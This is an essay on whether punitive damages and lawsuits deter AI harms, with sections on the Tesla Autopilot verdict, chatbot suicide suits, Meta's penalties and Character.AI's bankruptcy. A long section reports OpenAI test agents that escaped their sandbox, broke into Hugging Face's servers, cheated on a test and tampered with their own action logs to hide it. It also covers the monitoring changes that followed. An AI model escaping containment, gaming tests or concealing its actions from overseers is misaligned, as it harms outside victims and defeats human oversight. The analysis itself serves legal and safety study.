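The whole loss is the better measure for deterrence because a safeguard that prevented the crash would have saved all $129 million, not just a third. Under the multiplier rule, the jury's total is right if Tesla pays for 53 percent of such crashes, and the capped total if it pays for 76 percent. With a one-to-one limit, Tesla would pay less than the plaintiffs lost, which is too little to deter even if every such crash led to a verdict.

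Tesla's real chance of paying may well be below half. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal crashes involving Autopilot have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. If McGee had died instead of Benavides Leon, a blameless bystander, the same defect would have cost Tesla nothing in those states unless it chose to settle. Even car crashes, which are among the most visible AI failures, therefore often go unpunished for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the system is.

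### What the jury punished

Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, proved by clear and convincing evidence. But the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability, as the Washington Legal Foundation notes, so it is unclear whether the jury meant to punish the car's design, Tesla's marketing or the company's handling of evidence.

The case against the design rested on what Tesla knew. Tesla had McGee's strikeouts on record, and it let drivers use Autopilot on roads where it had instructed them not to in its manual.

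The plaintiffs also attacked the name "Autopilot", since other carmakers use more modest terms such as "driver assist". A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. There was no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard any of Musk's statements, although he said he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free.

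The dispute over evidence began when the plaintiffs asked for the data that a Tesla normally sends to the company after a crash. Tesla said it had never received the full set. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) found that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along. The plaintiffs learned this only because their experts recovered a copy from the car's computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. They accused Tesla of trying to delete the data, while Tesla blamed an inadequate search. Judge Bloom granted part of the plaintiffs' request for sanctions but not the automatic win they wanted, so the case went to trial.

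In asking for a new trial, Tesla objected to the evidence about its data, Musk's statements and other crashes. According to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, Tesla also claimed that Bloom had "rejected much of that evidence when offered to support punitive damages". If that is right, the award officially rests on the design and on what Tesla knew about misuse. The law also supports excluding Tesla's treatment of the data after the crash as a basis for the award, because it cannot have caused the crash. But the jurors still heard much of the other evidence, and Tesla argued that it had misled them.

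Other companies would learn a different lesson from each explanation. A company that thinks the jury punished the design will add geofencing. One that thinks it punished the marketing may only rename the product, which costs little, although a more modest name might also make drivers more careful. One that thinks it punished the missing data might keep better records or collect fewer. Trout's objection that developers cannot tell from an award which danger to fix applies even here, although the trial produced a great deal of evidence about one product.

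The recovered data also matters for less visible failures. The plaintiffs could prove that Tesla was wrong about the data because the car held a second copy. When an AI agent runs on a developer's own servers, the company may hold the only copy, so plaintiffs would depend on it to search honestly and well. Court orders do not always ensure that. Electrek reported that in October 2025 a different Florida judge sanctioned Tesla in another wrongful death case after finding "deliberate disregard" of two orders.

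### The same system in another court

In another Florida case over Autopilot, an appeals court refused to allow punitive damages. A trial judge in Palm Beach County had found "reasonable evidence" in November 2023 that Musk and other managers knew the system was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He allowed the family of Banner, a driver who died in a crash, to seek punitive damages. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) reversed that decision in *Tesla v. Banner*, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it.

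Six months later, the Miami jury awarded $200 million over a crash in the same year involving the same system. The federal appeals court will have to decide whether *Banner* rules out that award. *Banner* may carry less weight than it did, because Florida's Supreme Court held in June 2026 that judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff first asks to seek punitive damages, and that the clear and convincing standard applies only at trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Co* summarizes that ruling.

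The two cases make it hard for a developer to predict its liability. For much the same conduct, it could owe no punitive damages or $200 million, depending on the court.

### Autopilot's overall crash risk

Tesla's supporters argue that the verdict punished a technology that saves lives. The Washington Legal Foundation cites a National Safety Council article that links driver-assistance systems with fewer crashes and lower rates of insurance claims. It also cites the federal regulator's finding that human error is the major factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes. Neither measures Autopilot's own crash rate, since the article covers driver assistance in general and the finding covers human drivers. A useful study would compare drivers using Autopilot with similar drivers not using it on the same kinds of road.

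Tesla could deserve punishment even if Autopilot had a good overall safety record. Suppose Autopilot prevented ten deaths a year on highways and caused two on country roads. It would save eight lives a year, but if geofencing limited it to highways, it would save ten. As with the Pinto's fuel tank, punishment should depend on whether the company left out a cheap remedy for a particular danger.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. The Chamber warns that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. It also argues that Tesla could have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance, since the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needed these features. If driver assistance does prevent crashes, companies that withdrew it to avoid lawsuits would make the roads more dangerous, and nobody could sue over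 the crashes it would have prevented.

It is also uncertain how much Autopilot contributed to this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching it off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. They blamed his complacency and his confusion about what the system could do. That explanation is plausible for a driver with 23 strikeouts, but it would be hard to prove for any single crash.

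### Three proposed limits on punishment

The Washington Legal Foundation asks the appeals court to rule out punitive damages in product cases where the manufacturer met industry standards, where it took steps to reduce the risk, or where someone else was mainly responsible. Each limit has some appeal in a case about a distracted driver, but applying these limits to other AI systems would protect developers from punishment for many of the most dangerous failures.

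Industry standards are a reasonable guide to care when a field has decades of experience. Frontier developers are still working out how to contain AI agents, so a company could meet the standard while using methods that everyone in the industry knew to be weak. Nearly every frontier developer also takes some steps to reduce risk, so if any genuine effort were enough to avoid punitive damages, a court could seldom punish one for doing far too little. If a terrorist built a weapon with a model's help, the terrorist would almost always bear most of the blame, so a developer that had knowingly released the model without safeguards could avoid punitive damages.

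A ruling on Florida law would not bind courts in California, which has most of the suits against chatbot makers. But lawyers elsewhere would cite it, since few courts have ruled on punitive damages in AI cases.

A company that fears punitive damages can spend money on changing the law as well as its product. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. Electrek reports that a firm representing Tesla had recently begun lobbying on liability for such systems.

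### The chatbot suits by type of failure

The best-known chatbot suits are about young people who died by suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Other families also sued. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and asked for punitive damages. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI later settled. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI by June 2026.

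Florida then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, and eight more states sued the company on October 14. The table groups the suits by the failure they allege. Punitive damages could come mainly from the private suits.

| Alleged failure | Who has sued |
|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide, or failing to discourage it | The Raines and other families, Florida, the eight states |
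| Helping people commit violence | Florida, the eight states |
| Encouraging delusions or giving dangerous medical advice | The eight states |
| Making users dependent by imitating human emotion | Florida, the eight states |
| Making false claims of safety or reliability | Florida, the eight states |
| Collecting children's data improperly | A proposed class action, Florida, the eight states |
| Agents committing computer crimes or deceiving users | The eight states, with a separate count in Iowa |

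Most of the chatbot cases involve visible failures that leave a record of the conversations. These failures are also easier to sue over than similar harm on social media. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from suits over what their users post, but Stan reports that courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots because a chatbot generates its own text.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and made children addicted. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could deter in a way that punishing the company cannot, because Altman could not leave shareholders to pay. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of putting lives at risk to win an "AI arms race". Five weeks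 later, he asked the appeals court to throw out the Tesla verdict, arguing in part that large punitive awards discourage innovation. The cases differ, since an inattentive driver caused most of the harm in Key Largo. Even so, the failures a state pursues depend partly on its officials' priorities.

### Claims about testing and safety spending

Some complaints address how OpenAI manages risk as well as the harm to the plaintiffs. The Raines alleged that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into about a week to release a model before a Google announcement. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' complaints cite the unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, warnings from whistleblowers, and successive releases rushed out without enough testing.

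A rushed release can leave both visible and hidden dangers unfixed, so punishing a developer for rushing could make it more careful about both. The effect depends on what plaintiffs must prove. In a suit over a death, a family would normally have to show that the missing tests would have revealed the problem that harmed their child. A developer could respond by restoring its tests for conversations about self-harm while still rushing its tests of whether an agent can escape.

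The states' deception claims reach further because the wrong is the false promise itself. If a developer says it has tested its agents thoroughly when it has not, a state may be able to sue before the agents hurt anyone, without needing a plaintiff who has suffered a substantial loss. A developer could protect itself by promising less, but California's SB 53 still requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a state that found the framework to be false would have a specific statement to sue over.

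AI executives' public warnings about catastrophe may also help plaintiffs. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that these warnings will be readily available for use in court. An executive who has called a technology a threat to humanity cannot easily claim to have seen no danger. But punitive damages usually require knowledge of a more specific risk, such as a flaw in a test environment, and a general warning is weak evidence of that knowledge.

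### Meta's penalty and settlement

The states' claims can reach tens of billions of dollars, as they did against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle states' claims about its effects on teenagers' mental health. In October, it received a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy. The New Mexico case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

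The $25 billion is a civil penalty and the $17 billion is a settlement that Meta agreed to without a verdict, so neither is punitive damages. Hardly any Facebook user could have proved a loss large enough to support a punitive award. Statutes usually set civil penalties per violation, so the total can grow with the number of people misled even if each of them lost almost nothing. The penalty was 125 times the punitive damages against Tesla, although nobody had died. Civil penalties may therefore deter slow, hidden harm spread over many users far better than punitive damages do.

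The penalty may be reduced or overturned. It comes to about $12,000 for every resident of New Mexico, Meta expects to win on appeal, and Olson reports that legal experts expect a reduction. It also came nearly ten years after many of the details became public, though that delay weakens deterrence much less than the decades of delay over asbestos did. At the same 5 percent discount rate, a company would treat a $25 billion penalty due in ten years as about $15 billion today.

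### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Large awards deter only companies that can pay them. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the company's platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, though the sale still needs court approval. The bid is less than the compensatory damages Tesla owes for one crash and about a sixth of the punitive damages in the same case.

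If a jury now made an award of that size against Character.AI, the plaintiffs could collect only a small part of it. Punitive damages also rank behind ordinary creditors' claims when a bankrupt company liquidates under American law, so the punitive part is usually the first to go unpaid. The product may outlast the company. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promised that the service would keep running, although it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most earlier claims.

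The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since start-ups fail for many reasons, but it may still frighten other founders and investors. A small company already short of money, however, has little to lose from a huge verdict and may take risks to survive that a richer company would avoid. Google, which the families also sued, could easily have paid a large award. OpenAI could pay one too, so the threat is more serious for it than for a small company with little money.

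### Who gets to sue

Lawsuits show which failures people can sue over, but they are a poor guide to which failures do the most harm. Bernard and Hendrix describe 13 complaints filed against OpenAI over two days in October 2026. Their account mentions suicide, violence, medical advice, children's data and even bad tax advice, but no claim that a model helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Judging danger by the number of lawsuits could therefore lead someone to overlook the risk of such weapons.

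The number of suits also overstates how many people independently decided to sue. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Tech Justice Law, which worked on 16 of the private suits, specializes in harm to users and so finds more of it. No comparable group of lawyers looks for companies whose computers an AI agent has entered.

The suits may still reflect real differences in harm. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, some of them are in crisis, and even a small rate of bad replies could contribute to many deaths. Help with weapons may be absent from the complaints because it has not yet led to an attack, or because investigators never found the conversations. Court records look the same in both cases.

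## A dangerous failure without a damages suit: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There are no reports of injuries, and as of early December nobody appears to have sued for damages. The incident therefore shows what can happen after a dangerous failure when punitive damages play no direct part.

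### The harm and the delay in noticing it

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and reached credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

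Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover on July 20 that its own agents had carried out the attack. California later alleged that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which would reflect worse on OpenAI's monitoring. On either account, OpenAI took about a week to find out. Yet OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

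At OpenAI's request, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had put great effort into hiding their cheating on the test, including a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The tampering is a safety concern, and it would also matter in court, because a plaintiff would rely on those logs as evidence. The behaviour was not new. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some of those agents had tried to hide what they had done.

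### What Hugging Face could have claimed

Hugging Face had several possible claims, each with a serious obstacle.

| Claim | In Hugging Face's favour | Main obstacle | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI ran a dangerous test without its usual safeguards | The loss was mostly financial | Possible |
| Federal computer-fraud law | A person who did the same would probably have broken it | No human intended the intrusion | Not available |
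| California's computer-crime law | OpenAI cannot blame the AI's autonomy | OpenAI must have acted "knowingly" | Possible |
| Interference with property | Agents ran code on the company's servers | It must show damage or impaired use | Possible |

Negligence seems the best fit. Zick (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that switching off safety controls and then failing to contain the models "begins to look like a failure to exercise reasonable care", particularly when the harm falls on an outsider. But California's highest court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI would argue that the cost of staff time and replaced passwords is unrecoverable for the same reason. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had interfered with its servers,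 but the same court held in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003) that such a claim requires damage to the computer system or impaired functioning, not just unwanted use.

Liability under the computer-intrusion laws depends on the defendant's state of mind. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but this probably does not prove that the company acted knowingly.

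To win punitive damages, Hugging Face would also have had to prove malice, fraud or oppression by someone senior at OpenAI. It would have had plenty of material, including a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) in which fifteen state attorneys general cite press reports that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected. OpenAI's best answer is that the warnings did not reach the right people. It says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how the agents were communicating or what it meant. If that is true, it shows poor management but would make punitive damages less likely. A plaintiff might do better to ask who approved testing without the usual safeguards.

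### An $18 million award and what the incident cost anyway

Hugging Face does not seem to have published a figure for its loss. Suppose it spent $2 million on investigation and repairs, and proved everything it needed to. A court could uphold punitive damages of nine times that amount, or $18 million, so OpenAI would pay $20 million in all.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Punitive damages at one to one | $2 million |
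| Punitive damages at nine to one | $18 million |
| Computing power OpenAI used to investigate | $4 million to $15 million |
| Fall of 1 percent in the value of a company worth $500 billion (invented) | $5 billion |

The estimate for the investigation comes from experts quoted in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), which notes that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget. OpenAI's other costs were probably much larger. It paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors' trust would affect the price. Nobody has published a total for these costs, but even a very small fall in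 OpenAI's value would exceed the award.

A good lawyer would have tried to raise the award by counting the harm that Hugging Face narrowly avoided. If the agents could easily have destroyed $50 million of its data and business, a ratio of nine to one would allow $450 million in punitive damages. OpenAI would reply that the agents wanted to pass a test and had no reason to destroy anything. Harm that similar agents might have done to a bank or hospital would not count in the ratio under *Williams*, but it would count under Weil's formula.

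### What Hugging Face asked for instead

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what the agents did, so that researchers could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, which partly met the first.

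To win $100 million in court, with punitive damages at nine times compensatory damages, Hugging Face would have had to prove a loss of $10 million. What it requested instead would be more useful against hidden danger than a payment to one victim, but OpenAI could decline the request.

Hugging Face chose not to claim damages, although it knew that it had been harmed and soon knew who was responsible. It could surely have found a lawyer to pursue a possible $20 million, so the usual explanation for a missing lawsuit, that no lawyer would take the case, fits poorly here. It may have valued its relationship with OpenAI more than the money, since OpenAI was a customer and had offered to help with its defences. In OpenAI's July announcement, Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He has not permanently ruled out a suit, and California's computer-crime law gives victims three years to bring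 one.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on September 29. LASST says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the court finds that OpenAI did know, that finding could help a later plaintiff seeking punitive damages.

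### The states' response

State officials acted before any private plaintiff did. In their letter of August 3, the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could control them. But developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before release, so a long halt could leave a hazard undiscovered. Better containment would reduce the risk while allowing the tests to continue.

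On August 24, Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI and Sam Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It also subpoenaed the company. *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (Duggins, 2026) reports that the state wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law. By mid-September, OpenAI had not handed over everything Alabama asked for, according to Knowles (2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

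Eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, then sued OpenAI on October 14. Iowa's separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which Bernard and Hendrix single out, matters most here. The other states use the incident mainly as evidence that OpenAI made false safety claims, and a company can avoid making such claims by saying less. If Iowa wins on its count, OpenAI will have to change how it tests.

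California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued on November 16 over the agents alone. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This allegation supports the view that outsiders cannot easily learn about hidden failures, even with a subpoena.

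California wants court orders, the surrender of any unlawful gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. In either case, the state does not need to show how much Hugging Face lost, which is the main obstacle to a private claim.

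OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem facing "every major AI lab", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions. But if all the leading developers contain their agents poorly, that is a reason to act against more of them.

### The gap in reporting duties

In July, Bailey (2026) observed in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Only California's law was then in force. It requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An intrusion in which another company loses some data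 and a few weeks' work falls far below these thresholds.

California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that duty might have applied here. Bailey wrote a month before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the altered logs. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that the law exempts tests designed to elicit deception. This test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption may not cover it. A clearer law would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

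The public learned of the July attack because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to announce it. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a code repository, in May, but that became public only after July. Anthropic found three cases of its own when it searched its records in response to the news. Before that search, nobody could have sued Anthropic over them or reported them to a regulator.

### Did tort law miss it, or was it unnecessary?

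The incident arguably revealed more danger than any other AI failure of the year, although it killed nobody and the chatbot suits allege deaths. On one reading, tort law failed to deter it. The best evidence is that OpenAI did not monitor its models' reasoning in these tests, though it already did so in much of its training. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has improved those monitors since the incident, so the older ones might have done worse. Still, extending monitoring to a test of hacking ability would have cost little relative to the risk, and the threat of damages had not led OpenAI to do it.

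On the other reading, the failure came to light and OpenAI responded to it without a damages suit. The company now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made these changes within weeks, whereas the jury in the Key Largo case punished Tesla more than six years after the crash. OpenAI also moved staff towards containing its agents, work that lawsuits over visible harm might have displaced.

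The second reading describes this incident better, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for the next one. The victim was a technology company that could detect an unusual attack and attract wide attention to it, and OpenAI had a share sale to protect. A small business might not have noticed the attack. Reputational damage and action by state prosecutors depend on people hearing about a failure, just as jury awards do. Fear of a lawsuit may also have influenced OpenAI's response, even though Hugging Face never filed one.

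Another developer might publish less after seeing OpenAI's admissions used against OpenAI. But a developer whose agents escape now will have trouble claiming surprise. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) made that point two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the 80 admitted losses of control have since strengthened it. The next victim should find recklessness easier to prove, though its award will still depend on how much it lost.

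## Whether fixing the punished failure also reduces the hidden ones

OpenAI tightened its monitoring of agents after some of them broke into Hugging Face. Most of the safety changes AI companies have made under legal pressure concern other failures, mainly chatbots' conversations with teenagers and distressed users, and drivers' misplaced trust in Autopilot. Some of these changes might also make an escaped agent or an AI-assisted weapon less likely, and the more of them that do, the less it matters that people mostly sue over visible harm.

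### What the companies changed

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI tries to block sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia's suit, filed the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines' suit, regulators, press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's replies to people in distress | The same |
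| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several suits, a federal inquiry, new and proposed laws, press reports |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages | Suits, regulators, plans for adult content |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Suits, low use |
| February 2026 | Tesla stops using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing | A threatened licence suspension, the Miami verdict |
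| May 2026 | OpenAI gives ChatGPT notes on earlier signs of danger | Suits, regulators |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches a separate ChatGPT for teenagers | Suits, including Florida's |

Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a day to design, so the company either knew the suit was coming or had already begun the work.

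A year later, Character.AI went much further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The ban affected about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), an expensive step for a company that went bankrupt within a year. Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research, but a defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it.

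The timing suggests that pressure from officials finally prompted Character.AI to act. Garcia's suit had been pending for a year, while the Federal Trade Commission had been questioning chatbot companies for less than two months. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before, two U.S. senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. But officials and reporters had probably learned much of what they knew about Character.AI from the families' suits, so the suits deserve some indirect credit. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), without saying how much each had contributed.

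There is a stronger case that the Raines' suit led to OpenAI's parental controls. The company announced them after the family sued in August 2025, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes, and launched them on September 29. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credited advice from experts and from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two attorneys general were then deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which gave them unusual influence.

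Some of OpenAI's work on distressed users also began before the suit. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched earlier that August, gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. The suit probably made the company move faster and may have determined which protections came first.

Two of OpenAI's later changes had commercial motives as well. It introduced age prediction as it prepared to allow adult content on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), and it could hardly allow such content without separating adults from children. It said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Sam Altman had acknowledged that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm", as The Decoder reported, but he had also promised to keep it for paying adults. OpenAI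 left the model available to businesses that build their own products on it (OpenAI, 2026), which suggests that safety was not the only reason for retiring it from ChatGPT.

Tesla's most visible change, giving up the name "Autopilot", owed more to a regulator than to the jury. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, and an administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, shortly before the Miami verdict. In December 2025 the DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name or lose its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla complied, as the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms. The verdict may have made Tesla readier to give up the name, but the threat to its licence is enough to explain the decision. Tesla also dropped Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, from new cars,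 and InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* links that decision to the same ruling. Tesla had already made an important design change in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on inattentive drivers after an investigation by the federal safety regulator.

No jury had awarded punitive damages against a chatbot maker when OpenAI and Character.AI made their changes. The companies were responding to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and nobody can tell from the timing how much the threat of punitive damages influenced them.

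### Which fixes could serve more widely

Most of these changes would do nothing about hidden failures. Age checks and parental controls affect who can use a chatbot and when, but someone seeking a biological weapon may well be an adult, and neither measure applies to an agent in a test environment. Renaming Autopilot affects only drivers. A fix can also address only part of the problem that prompted it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that Character.AI's ban left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on chatbots.

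OpenAI's notes on earlier signs of danger are the best candidate for wider use. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual summaries that a specially trained model writes when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time, so a request that seems innocent on its own may look different in light of what the same person said last week. The notes mainly address suicide, self-harm and violence against others. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe replies rose by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining failures could be few or many.

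The same method could catch a weapon-maker who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. If OpenAI does, work that followed lawsuits over suicide will have helped with one of the most dangerous hidden failures. The method would help less with agents that act outside their limits, because it looks for bad intentions in the user, and no user had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

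OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests before release. It then added tests of how models treat under-18s, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A company that gets used to delaying a model because of a bad result may do the same for other hazards. But these tests cover only specific failures, and lawsuits influenced which ones were included.

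More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, and few of them could have worked on containing agents instead. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, their work on the visible task took little effort away from the hidden one. The engineers who trained and tested the update may have been able to work on containment, but OpenAI has not said what they would otherwise have done.

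The scores from that update show roughly how far such a fix spreads to other failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the ChatGPT model of August 15 with the one OpenAI deployed on October 3. An AI grader judged whether each reply broke the company's rules.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October | Fall in unacceptable replies |
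|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Users intending self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 83.4% | 24% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | None: a 12% rise |

The failures that OpenAI had targeted in replies to people in crisis almost disappeared from its tests, but the fixes evidently did not make the chatbot more reliable about everything else. Help with violent wrongdoing, the category closest to helping a weapon-maker, fell by about a quarter, and replies about extremism got slightly worse. On a separate test of factual questions, the share of false answers rose from 49 to 52 percent.

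The table probably exaggerates the gap between targeted and other failures. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the two tests with the biggest gains were new. If some of the August model's failures were due to chance, any later model would do better on those cases even without a fix. The update may also have included other safety work, so the smaller improvements may not have come from the work on distress.

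### Training against one failure

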